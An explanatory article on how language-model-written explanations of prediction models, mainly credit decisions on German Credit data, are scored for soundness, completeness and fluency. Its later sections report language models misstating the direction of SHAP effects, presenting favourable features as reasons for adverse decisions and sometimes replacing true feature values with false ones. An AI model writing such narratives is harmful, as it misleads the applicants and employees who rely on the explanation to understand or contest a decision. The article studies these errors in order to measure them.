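# Soundness, Completeness and Fluency in Explanations Written by Language Models

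## From a prediction to a written explanation

In machine learning, a written explanation is a short prose account of why a model gave its output for a particular case. Banks use models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate patients' risk of illness. The standard tools for examining a model produce numbers and charts, which people without technical training struggle to read. In the 2020s, researchers began to use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to turn those numbers into paragraphs.

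Soundness, completeness and fluency are measures of how good a written explanation is. Soundness is how far its statements are true of the thing explained. Completeness is how much it covers of what it should explain. Fluency is how natural the text reads, or how well it matches a wanted style, regardless of whether it is true. An explanation can read well and mention every factor in a decision but get the direction of one factor's effect wrong, and a reader who has only the explanation has no sure way to notice.

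### Prediction models and SHAP values

A prediction model takes the features of a case, such as an applicant's age, housing status and requested amount, and usually returns a class ("good risk") or a probability. An algorithm fits the model to past cases with known outcomes, and the model then predicts outcomes for new ones. A random forest, one common type, combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the features. A person can follow one tree from top to bottom but not a hundred at once, and a neural network with billions of parameters has no such path to follow.

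SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a common way round the difficulty. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The method leaves the model untouched and gives each feature of one case a number, its SHAP value, which measures how far that feature pushed this one prediction up or down from a baseline. The baseline is the model's average output over a set of reference cases. Baseline and contributions add up to the prediction:

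f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for case x, φ₀ is the baseline, m is the number of features, and each of φ₁ to φₘ is the SHAP value of one feature.

The rule for sharing out the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a loan model uses two features, amount and age, to predict the probability of default, and its average output is 0.30. For a certain applicant, the expected output is 0.50 if only the amount is known, 0.20 if only the age is known, and 0.34 if both are known. If the amount is revealed first, it adds 0.20, and age then subtracts 0.16. If age is revealed first, it subtracts 0.10, and the amount then adds 0.14. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, +0.17 for the amount and −0.13 for age. Adding them to the average output gives the applicant's prediction,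 0.30 + 0.17 − 0.13 = 0.34. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so practical software takes shortcuts, and researchers dispute how well the resulting scores match the model.

### An applicant from the German Credit data

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give a real case. They trained a random forest on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, to sort people into good and bad credit risks. One applicant was a woman of 22 who rented her home and asked for 3,632 euros over 24 months. The model classed her as a good risk. These are the five SHAP values that Cedro and Martens report for her:

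| Feature | Her value | SHAP value | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 | bad risk |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 | good risk |
| Housing | rents | −0.04 | good risk |
| Duration | 24 months | −0.03 | good risk |
| Sex | female | −0.03 | good risk |

The last column depends on a sign convention that the numbers alone do not show. Here, a positive score pushes the output towards bad risk. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, instead treat a positive score as support for whichever class the model predicted. Under their convention, the plus sign beside the credit amount would mean that it pushed the output away from bad risk.

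The largest score in the table points away from the model's prediction. The other four point towards good risk and together outweigh it, by 0.22 to 0.13, so the five scores sum to −0.09. Cedro and Martens publish neither the baseline nor the scores of the remaining features, so nobody can recover the model's output from these figures.

The forest predicted credit risk only moderately well. Given a random pair of one good and one bad applicant from the test data, it ranked the two correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An explanation of its prediction for this applicant can still be sound. Burton and colleagues stress that feature scores carry no information about a classifier's accuracy. The scores describe what drove the prediction, whether or not the applicant went on to repay her loan.

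### From the scores to a narrative

Turning the prediction about the applicant into a written explanation takes five steps. The prediction model classifies her, and SHAP scores her features. A program then selects the features with the largest absolute scores. It writes these features and their scores into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as its instructions. The language model returns a narrative, meaning connected prose about the prediction. The numerical explanation in the prompt, here the SHAP table, is called the source explanation.

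In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) give a prompt of this kind for a model that predicts house prices. They kept the top three features of each house and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each feature's name, value, SHAP contribution and average value across houses. In their example, a second floor of 854 square feet (average 583) added $12,758 to the predicted price, a construction date of 2003 added $9,116, and a basement of 856 square feet (average about 1,074) took off $6,158. In the rest of the prompt, they explained what the prediction was about and asked for a simple narrative.

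Choosing the top features limits completeness before the language model writes anything. A narrative written from three scores can cover all three and still leave out most of what moved the prediction, if many small contributions were not selected. Length limits have a similar effect. Cedro and Martens limited GPT-4.1 to five sentences, which typically left room for four or five features.

The instructions also affect what a checker can verify. The prompt in XAIstories, an earlier method by Martens and colleagues, instructs the language model to begin with the most important features, leave out the numerical scores, and suggest why each feature contributed in the direction it did, using outside knowledge where possible. A SHAP table doesn't contain these reasons. The score for age shows that being 22 moved the output by −0.12, but not why. Any reason in the narrative has to come from the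 language model's general knowledge, so a checker can't use the source explanation to confirm or refute it.

Many earlier systems filled feature names and scores into fixed sentences, which made the output easy to control but stiff to read. In 2023, Burton and colleagues instead trained two smaller language models, T5 and BART, on narratives written by people. Eight computer science experts wrote 700 narratives while looking at charts of feature scores, yet about a third failed a manual check for accuracy and for answering the questions set, leaving 469.

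In one of their cases, a classifier labelled a wine "high quality" with a probability of 94.37%. The scores came from LIME, an alternative to SHAP, and the largest were 0.10 for volatile acidity and 0.09 for sulphates. A program replaced the feature names with codes such as F4 and F6 and flattened the table into a line of text for the language model. The language model wrote its narrative using the codes, and another program then restored the real names. Shuffling the codes pushed the language model to learn the link between scores and text, because it could not rely on associations with particular feature names. The XAIstories prompt instead supplies the real names and invites the language model to use what it knows about them. This makes the narrative richer but also lets the language model's expectations influence it.

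### Rewording, explaining and self-explaining

Zytek and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a language model to explain a prediction model. In their own work, the language model rewords an explanation, such as a table of scores, that an established algorithm has already computed. In other work, the language model explains the prediction model directly, and they cite *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* by Kroeger and colleagues (2023) as an example. A language model can also give a self-explanation, which is an explanation of its own answer, as when a user asks a chatbot why it recommended one treatment over another.

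The cases differ in what the text can be checked against. When a language model rewords an existing explanation, a checker can compare the narrative with the source feature by feature, to see whether the directions and order are right and whether anything is missing. When it explains another model without a source explanation, the checker has to test the prediction model itself, for instance by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as the text implies. A self-explanation can be tested that way too, but the system that wrote the text is also the one being examined. It may have produced the answer by one process and the explanation by another, and fluent first-person prose is no evidence that the two match.

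Rewording is the easiest of these to grade, which partly explains why so much of the research concerns it. But a narrative can match its SHAP table in every detail and still mislead readers about the model if the table describes the model poorly.

### Where the terms come from

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. They applied these terms to the explanations that a music recommender gave its listeners. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. An explanation is less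 sound if it uses a simpler set of rules to explain a system of weighted features, and less complete if it describes only part of the system's reasoning.

Jianlong Zhou and colleagues listed soundness, completeness, clarity and parsimony in a 2021 survey, *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*. Zytek and colleagues adapted the list to narratives written by language models. They kept soundness and completeness, measured parsimony by counting words, and replaced clarity with fluency, which they defined as how natural a narrative sounds, or how much it sounds like something a human peer would say in conversation. They also added context-awareness, for the background information that a language model can supply beyond the source explanation.

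Kulesza and colleagues (2013) defined soundness as how truthfully an explanation describes the system that made the recommendation. Zytek and colleagues (2024) score a narrative against the source explanation, so a correct retelling of a bad SHAP table gets full marks for soundness. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a soundness score means little unless its author says what the explanation was compared with.

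The analogy with logic also has limits. A single false theorem makes a deductive system unsound, but explanations can be sound or complete to different degrees, which is why Kulesza and colleagues include "the extent to which" in both definitions. Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Zytek and colleagues reserve the middle mark on their three-point soundness scale for misleading remarks, such as calling a rating of 5 out of 10 "high". Measuring degrees also requires a rule for counting errors. Suppose one narrative about the German Credit applicant reverses the effect of her sex and another reverses the effect of the credit amount. Each gets four of the five directions right, but the error about the credit amount concerns a score more than four times as large.

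Completeness departs further than soundness from its meaning in logic. A logical system is complete if it can prove every true statement, but hardly any borrower wants an explanation that covers every branch of every tree in a model. Zytek and colleagues therefore treat a middling completeness score as better than a high one for some audiences. Fluency has no counterpart in logic.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), called an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They urged researchers to keep the two apart. They too argued for degrees of faithfulness, because a strict yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. Many researchers now also call a narrative faithful if it matches its source explanation, which is a narrower claim. Most people would expect a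 lender to hold an age of 22 against the German Credit applicant, but in her SHAP table it counts in her favour. A sentence that listed her youth as a drawback would therefore be plausible but unfaithful to the source explanation.

### The right to an explanation

An error of that kind matters most to the person the model decides about, and European law gives that person a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, consolidated text) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, from the organisation that used the system. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate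 people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Article 86 took effect with it. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, without postponing Article 86. The right therefore applies today without the rules that determine which systems it covers, and it is unclear how much a refused applicant can gain from it in the meantime.

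Borrowers may have a better route to an explanation than Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit entitles them to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing. Member states had to apply that directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

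BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An unsound explanation can make this harder. If a lender tells a refused applicant that the length of the loan counted against her when it had counted in her favour, she may dispute the wrong point, or reapply for a shorter loan and get a worse score.

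## Soundness: whether each statement is true

An applicant who wants to dispute a loan refusal has to work from individual statements in the explanation, such as that her loan was too long or that the amount mattered most, so soundness is easiest to define one statement at a time. A narrative is sound to the extent that its checkable statements agree with its source explanation. A statement is checkable if the source contains the fact that would confirm or refute it. The source is everything in the prompt about the case: the SHAP values, the feature values, usually the predicted probability, and sometimes average values for comparison.

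Under this definition, leaving out a feature makes a narrative less complete but no less sound. Soundness also doesn't cover statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute, though they may still mislead the reader.

### Splitting a narrative into claims

The sentence "At 3,632 euros, the amount she asked for mattered most, and it counted against her" makes three claims: a feature value (3,632 euros), a direction of effect (towards bad risk) and a rank in importance (first). In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) extract such claims automatically. They prompt a second language model, the extractor, to read a finished narrative and list the value, sign and rank it gives for each feature. Fixed rules then compare the list with the SHAP table. The ranking uses absolute SHAP values, so a feature that pushes strongly against the prediction can still come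 first. A SHAP value that counts towards one class counts equally against the other, so the researchers also instruct the narrating model to describe every effect relative to the same class.

These claims leave out the prediction itself. A narrative could describe every feature correctly and still give the wrong result, so *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) also checks the predicted probability. The five language models tested always stated it correctly, except for the small ministral-14b, which was correct 90.5% of the time on one of the four datasets.

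Features that should not be in the narrative need a separate check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude any extracted feature that does not exist in the dataset from the calculation, so an invented feature does not count against the narrative. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, instead require that every feature in the narrative be among those supplied in the prompt. They apply the rule to a 34-year-old applicant who earned $92,000, asked to borrow the same amount, and had a 94% probability of default according to their model. Phi-2, a small language model, wrote that the applicant's age, income, housing status and plan to fund a venture all raised the risk. According to the scores, only housing status raised it, and the other three features lowered it. Mentioning age also broke the rule, because age was not among the four features in the prompt. Pratama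 and Tseng present this as a single documented failure and do not estimate how often such failures occur.

### Sign, rank and value accuracy

Once the claims are in a list, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compute three scores with the same formula:

accuracy = (number of items that match the source) / (n − u)

Here n is the number of features that the extractor found in the narrative, and u is the number of those for which the narrative gives no such item. The formula gives sign accuracy when applied to directions, rank accuracy when applied to the order of importance, and value accuracy when applied to the stated values.

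Suppose a language model wrote this about the German Credit applicant: "Her age of 22 mattered most and counted in her favour. Next came the amount, 3,632 euros, which counted against her. Her housing helped a little, the 36-month term hurt slightly, and her sex helped least." The claims compare with her SHAP table as follows.

| Feature | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22, right | favourable, right | first, wrong (second) |
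| Credit amount | 3,632, right | unfavourable, right | second, wrong (first) |
| Housing | not given | favourable, right | third, right |
| Duration | 36, wrong (24) | unfavourable, wrong | fourth, right |
| Sex | not given | favourable, right | fifth, right |

Four of the five directions match, so sign accuracy is 80%. Rank accuracy is 60%. Value accuracy excludes the two missing items, so it is two out of three, or 67%.

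He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use the same three measures but count an unstated item as correct, because they don't regard a vague word like "many" as an error. Their rule would raise the value accuracy above from 67% to 80%. It would also give a narrative with no values a score of 100%, whereas under the 2024 formula the value accuracy would be undefined, because the denominator would be zero. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

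In the 2024 scheme, the extractor can omit only values. It has to assign each feature a positive or negative sign, even if the wording leaves the direction unclear, so some recorded errors are really ambiguities. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that sign accuracy across four models was 96% to 99% with a detailed prompt that told the language model to make sign and rank clear, compared with 77% to 92% with a minimal prompt. Clearer wording probably accounts for some of that gain.

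Van den Bulck and colleagues provide more recent figures. They took 100 German Credit applicants whom a random forest had classed as bad risks and gave each language model the three features with the largest SHAP values for each applicant. These are the average accuracies:

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
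| mistral-large-2512 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| ministral-14b | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

Copying values is the easiest task for all five models. They differ most on direction, where gpt-4o-mini gets about two in five wrong (the next section discusses why). Applicants also need to know the direction most, so a single average over all three columns would make the weaker models look better than they are.

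People make mistakes at this task too. Members of the 2024 paper's research team wrote 60 narratives from the same kind of prompt. Over repeated extractions, these narratives scored about 97% on sign, 94% to 97% on rank and 93% to 95% on value. Rounding may explain part of the lower value score, because the team had asked its writers to avoid needlessly exact figures and the formula as written counts only exact matches.

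Rank accuracy needs the most careful interpretation. In the example above, the narrative puts age ahead of the credit amount, and the formula counts this one mistake as two errors. The mistake is small, because the two scores are 0.12 and 0.13 in absolute size. Swapping the first and fifth features would be far worse, but would also give 60%. Moving the fifth feature to the front and leaving the others in order would change every rank and give 0%.

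Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as an alternative. It is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five features make ten pairs, and swapping the first two features leaves nine pairs in the right order, for a tau of 0.8. Swapping the first and fifth gives −0.4, and moving the fifth to the front gives 0.2. These figures match the seriousness of the mistakes much better, although tau also ignores how close two scores are. Van den Bulck and colleagues report that 82% of rank errors in their study were reorderings of the correct top three features, so a low rank accuracy usually doesn't mean that the language model picked the wrong features.

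Sometimes a narrative's ranking of features is unclear. He and Martens describe a narrative that presented four features in the correct order but introduced the fourth with "most critically". Their extractor ranked that feature second. In another narrative, the second feature "slightly" improved the odds and the third gave a "minor" boost, and a reader could reasonably rank those two either way.

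### One grade for the whole narrative

Other researchers grade the narrative as a whole instead of each claim. In their first paper, Zytek and colleagues gave a narrative 0 for any objective error, 1 for a misleading statement and 2 if it contained no errors. They did the grading themselves, on 90 narratives each from GPT-3.5, which averaged 1.211, and GPT-4, which averaged 1.789. They considered GPT-4's errors few, but thought that high-stakes uses would need a consistent 2.

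An average on this scale is hard to interpret because it combines misleading narratives with false ones, and a lender would care a great deal about the difference. GPT-4's figure means that its 90 narratives lost a total of 19 points. That could be 19 misleading narratives with no false statements, or nine narratives with outright errors and one that was misleading.

In *Explingo*, a system in which one language model writes narratives and another grades them, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) dropped the middle grade, "misleading", and replaced the scale with a yes-or-no grade. They had found "misleading" so subjective that neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. Under the new rule, a narrative is accurate if everything in it is correct, even if it leaves some features out. The change made grading more consistent, but narratives can still contain misleading statements,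 and a grader now has to call each one either an error or acceptable.

A yes-or-no grade also treats one error in ten claims the same as one error in two. Averages over claims, however, hide how many narratives contain an error. He and Martens's starting set of 100 narratives averaged 90.0% on rank, 95.8% on sign and 99.0% on value, so about 95% of all the items were correct, yet 31 narratives contained at least one error. (He and Martens had picked the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement.) Claim-level accuracy is the better measure for comparing language models, because it shows what kind of mistakes they make. A yes-or-no grade makes more sense for deciding whether to send a particular narrative to an applicant. Zytek and colleagues propose using theirs this way, and showing the applicant a chart instead if the narrative fails.

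### Statements that are hard to grade

**Comparatives.** A claim that a loan is "larger" than usual can be checked only if the prompt includes an average and the checker uses the same one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues supply the average over the training data, while Van den Bulck and colleagues supply the average among accepted applicants. A loan can be longer than one of these averages and shorter than the other.

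This may have caused an odd result in *Explingo*. One of its test sets concerned PDF files that might contain malware, and the sample narratives called file sizes "large" although the prompt gave no typical sizes. Under the two best prompt designs, the grader gave every narrative for this set zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the comparisons caused the zeros. But the lack of typical sizes can't be the whole explanation, because the sample narrative for a second PDF set also used "larger" without a benchmark, and the narratives for that set got full marks.

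**Rounding.** *Explingo* counts approximate values as accurate, which is sensible for most readers. For example, "about $16,400" is a fair way to report a contribution of $16,382.07. But it is hard to decide how much approximation to allow. One of the paper's examples of a casual style turns $4,782 into "about $4,700", although the nearest hundred is $4,800. The error is under 2% and would hardly matter to a house buyer, but it would fail both an exact-match rule and a nearest-hundred rule. Evaluators have to set a tolerance in advance, and it should be zero for borderline figures, such as a probability just under a cut-off.

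In ordinary English, a "positive influence" is a good one, but in a SHAP table, a positive score means that a feature raises the model's output. When the output is the risk of default, these meanings are opposites. TalkToModel, a system that fills fixed sentences with feature names, generated text for the German Credit applicant that gives a prediction of good credit risk and then describes the credit amount as having "a positive influence on the prediction". This correctly describes the plus sign, but most applicants would wrongly take it to mean that the amount had helped them. Naming the outcome, as in "pushed the prediction towards bad risk", removes the ambiguity.

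**Background reasons.** Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether a football team will win a man-of-the-match award. A narrative might state that the team's many fouls lowered its chances because people dislike aggressive play. A SHAP table can confirm the effect of the fouls but contains no information about the reason for it. They call such reasons assumptions, have the extractor record them separately, and treat them as a matter of plausibility. Zytek and colleagues reward them, giving the top mark for context-awareness only to narratives that suggest a possible reason for a contribution.

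Soundness does not cover assumptions, so a narrative full of invented reasons can score 100%. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether unreasonable assumptions could be detected by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to be unreasonable, perplexity fell for only five. But when they had language models write narratives from SHAP tables with reversed signs and order, the assumptions did not become consistently more surprising. The measure was also uninformative when He and Martens tried it. Even a perfect version would only show that a reason sounds familiar, and a familiar reason may have nothing to do with why the prediction model gave a feature its weight. For now, the best a checker can do is count the assumptions and report the number beside the soundness score.

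Cedro and Martens want narratives to identify cause-effect mechanisms, and they measure this partly by counting phrases such as "because" and "due to". A sentence containing "because" can describe either the model or the borrowers it rates. "The model rated her a lower risk because she is 22" is a loose but defensible reading of a negative SHAP value for age. SHAP values don't support "She is a lower risk because she is 22", since that is a claim about borrowers and the values describe only the model.

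Even the defensible version can lead readers to a wrong conclusion about what would happen if a feature changed. In the two-feature loan example of the previous section, the credit amount had a SHAP value of +0.17. Given only the applicant's age, the model's expected output would have been 0.20 instead of 0.34, a difference of 0.14. The SHAP value averages the amount's contribution over both orders of adding the features, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the amount, let alone the effect of asking for a smaller loan.

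Narratives can also suggest a sequence of events that the SHAP table does not support. In one text for the German Credit applicant, the model "first noted" the credit amount. A SHAP table ranks features by the size of their effect and does not record the order in which a random forest used them. The phrase makes the text read like a story, and none of the three accuracy scores would reflect the error.

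### Grading the German Credit texts by hand

Cedro and Martens print seven explanations of why the model classed the 22-year-old applicant as a good risk. They compare how the explanations read but do not grade them for truth. Two come from fixed templates, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other five using the prompts of Explingo and XAIstories and variants of them. "Zero-Shot" means that the prompt contained no example narratives, and "Narratives" means that Cedro and Martens added their own rules for telling a story.

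The grades follow the sign convention of her SHAP table in the previous section, where a positive score pushes towards bad risk, so only the credit amount counted against her. Cedro and Martens read the signs the same way in a sample narrative about this applicant, although that sample lists the purpose of the loan instead of its duration.

The table shows whether each text gets the direction of each feature right. Where the wording only implies a direction, the grade is based on the most natural reading. The last column weights each direction by the absolute size of its score, an extension that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest but do not develop.

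| Text | Amount | Age | Housing | Duration | Sex | Right | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | right | right | right | right | right | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Templated Explanation | right | right | right | right | omitted | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Explingo | right | right | right | right | right | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Explingo Zero-Shot | right | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | 1 of 5 | 37% |
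| Explingo Narratives | right | right | reversed | reversed | right | 3 of 5 | 80% |
| XAIstories | reversed | reversed | reversed | right | unclear | 1 of 4 | 9% |
| XAIstories Narratives | right | reversed | reversed | reversed | right | 2 of 5 | 46% |

The original Explingo text is the plainest of the five that GPT-4.1 wrote. In one sentence, it lists the credit amount as increasing "the predicted value" and the other four features as decreasing it. Every direction is correct, but the reader has to know that the predicted value is a risk. The two template texts are correct only if "positive influence" refers to the sign of the score. If it means that a feature supports the prediction of good risk, every direction in both is wrong.

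The Explingo Zero-Shot explanation misinterprets the minus signs, which the plainer text leaves the reader to interpret. It correctly describes renting, the loan's duration and the applicant's sex as having "smaller negative impacts on the prediction", but then states that they made her more likely to count as a bad risk. It also presents her age as a risk and doesn't mention that the model classed her as a good risk. A reader would probably think that she had been refused.

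Adding the storytelling rules to this prompt corrected the direction for age, but the resulting text understates age's effect. It says age "slightly" reduced the risk, although age's score is almost as large as the credit amount's. The directions for housing and duration are still reversed. The text says sex has "a small negative impact on the risk score", which is right if read literally and wrong if "negative" means harmful. It ends by saying the amount tipped the prediction towards higher risk, which is the opposite of the actual result.

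The two XAIstories texts are harder to grade because nearly every statement in them is hedged. In the original version, the large credit amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability", which presents the one unfavourable feature as favourable. Her age "did not outweigh the positive signals from other aspects", which implies that it counted against her. Her sex "did not significantly sway the prediction", which gives no direction. A stricter grader could mark most of these directions as unstated, and the rule that drops unstated items would then leave almost nothing to score. Value accuracy would still be 100%, because the values in the text (3,632, 22 and 24 months) are all correct.

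The version with added rules also has a gap in its logic. It describes the amount, the applicant's age, her housing and the loan's duration as possible concerns that did not outweigh the "positive signals", but the only feature left that could be a positive signal is her sex, which has one of the two smallest scores in the table.

Under the opposite sign convention, Explingo Zero-Shot would have four directions right instead of one, and XAIstories would have three out of four. One applicant and one text per prompt are also too few to estimate how often any of these prompts produces errors. In these texts, GPT-4.1 got every direction right when it kept to the terms of the SHAP table, and made its mistakes when it interpreted them.

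Connected prose can avoid such mistakes. The sample narrative by Cedro and Martens is also written as a story, in which the amount pushes towards bad risk and the applicant's age is "the strongest counterweight". It states which outcome each feature favours, and all five directions are correct.

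## Plausible falsehoods: when expectations override the source

GPT-4.1 got several directions wrong in the German Credit texts because it misinterpreted minus signs. A language model can also get a direction wrong because of expectations it learned in training. Its training text contains many statements that long loans are risky and that students who failed before tend to fail again. Most SHAP tables match such statements, so the model gives the same direction whether it relies on the table or on its training. When a table contradicts them, the model sometimes gives the expected direction instead of the table's. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the source explanation.

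Plausible falsehoods tend to appear where an explanation matters most. Suppose a credit model has learned from odd data that missed payments count in an applicant's favour. The lender would want to know this, but a narrative that lists the missed payments as a drawback makes the model look sensible.

### Reversed SHAP tables

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues came across the problem in 2024, while testing their accuracy measures on deliberately faulty narratives. They took 60 cases, 20 each from the German Credit, student results and football match datasets, and altered the table of the top four features for each case. They reversed the order of importance, so that the fourth feature received the largest score, and flipped every feature's sign. In one altered table, for example, scoring five goals might lower a team's chance of a man-of-the-match award. Each feature kept its real value, average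 and description. Four language models wrote narratives from the altered tables, and the researchers compared these narratives with the original tables.

By this measure, a language model that followed the altered table would get every sign wrong. With genuine tables, the four models misstated at most about 4% of signs, so only about 4% should have matched the original by accident, but the actual shares were much higher. The ranges below cover four runs of the experiment.

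| Language model | Signs matching the original, genuine tables | Signs matching the original, altered tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3–98.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.2% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3–98.8% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 98.3–99.6% | 15.0–17.5% |

On German Credit alone, the share of "corrected" signs ranged from 21% for Mistral Large to 40% for Llama 3 70B. But the order of importance almost always followed the altered table, with only 1% to 6% of ranks matching the original. General knowledge can suggest a feature's sign, such as that goals help a team, but it rarely shows which of two features mattered more in one prediction. A language model can also take the order straight from the rows.

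Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pooled 320 narratives about students to see which signs the language models had changed. The models most often changed back the sign for the number of classes a student had failed, perhaps because it is hard to explain how failing classes could help. The changes also went in the intuitive direction, so that the narratives again described frequently going out as bad for grades.

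The researchers warn against reading much into that direction. In the original tables, a feature's sign depended strongly on whether its value was above or below average. For example, a student with more past failures than average would usually have had a score pointing towards failing the course. The manipulation reversed the sign of this score, so the only possible sign error was to change it back. The direction of the changes was therefore largely fixed in advance. There is better evidence in which features were changed most often, although the researchers plot counts, and a feature that appears in more tables has more chances to be changed.

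The altered tables may also have contradicted the prediction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe changing only the order and the signs, so the prompts presumably still gave the original predicted probability. If a student had a 90% chance of passing but all four features now pointed towards failure, a language model could change a sign back just to make the narrative fit the prediction. The experiment can't separate this effect from the influence of general knowledge. It also can't show how often either one distorts narratives written from genuine tables, since few of those are wrong in every row.

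### Four hundred adverse decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this happens with tables of real data. Besides the German Credit applicants of the previous section, their study covers private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. Random forests predicted which employees would leave the company, which secondary-school students would fail the final year and which law students would fail the bar exam. If the predicted probability exceeded a set threshold, the hypothetical decision was to deny the employee a promotion, require the student to take remedial classes or reject the law school applicant.

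Again the researchers sampled 100 adverse decisions from each dataset and gave the same five language models the top three features, with a limit of 250 words. Their prompt stated that a positive score pushes towards the adverse outcome, which leaves no doubt about the sign convention. These are the shares of directions that each language model got right:

| Language model | Saudi employees | Students | Law students | All four datasets |
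|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| ministral-14b | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

The last column includes German Credit, where sign accuracy was lowest on average. Even claude-sonnet-4-6 misstated about 17 of some 1,200 directions.

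In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models, gpt-4o-mini and ministral-14b, did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. If the 86% figure holds for each small model separately, both misdescribed fewer than one in ten unfavourable features. A language model that simply confused plus and minus would get both kinds wrong about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that expectations caused the errors.

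Three feature values account for 43% of the sign errors on German Credit: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". All three sound bad, but the random forest counted them in the applicant's favour. gpt-4o-mini never described them correctly, while claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 were correct in 80% to 94% of cases.

One narrative by claude-sonnet-4-6 shows how to handle such a value. It tells an applicant who wanted a 48-month loan that their "critical" history "actually worked in your favor", and adds that over 40% of approved borrowers have the same history. That percentage, which came from the prompt, gives the reader some reason to believe a surprising statement.

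Every decision in the study was adverse, so the 86% figure can't show whether language models make the opposite mistake when a decision is favorable, by presenting a person's weaknesses as strengths.

### How a favourable feature becomes a drawback

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the narratives behind the differences they found between social groups, and describe two ways in which false statements arise. One is that an expectation about a feature outweighs its score. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every case. In 37 of 39 cases, gpt-4o-mini reversed this effect, with the justification that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This random forest did not treat the feature that way, though the claim may well be true of employees in general. An employee who read the narrative would wrongly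 conclude that her short career had raised her predicted risk of leaving.

The same thing can happen to the order of importance. On German Credit, gpt-4o-mini put the checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank.

Other falsehoods arise when none of the listed features supports the decision. This can happen because the baseline and the remaining features also contribute to the output, and because a threshold can be low. A predicted 10% probability of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes. For a third of the students, all three top features pushed towards passing. In these cases, both Mistral models described favourable features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt gave the threshold, so a sound narrative could have explained that the main features favoured the student but the threshold was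 low. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose their thresholds to obtain enough adverse decisions, so such cases may be rarer in practice.

In some narratives about Saudi employees, gpt-4o-mini changed the facts as well as their effect. It replaced an employee's value for a feature with the most common value among promoted employees, then explained the false value. For employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

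### Why some groups receive more false explanations

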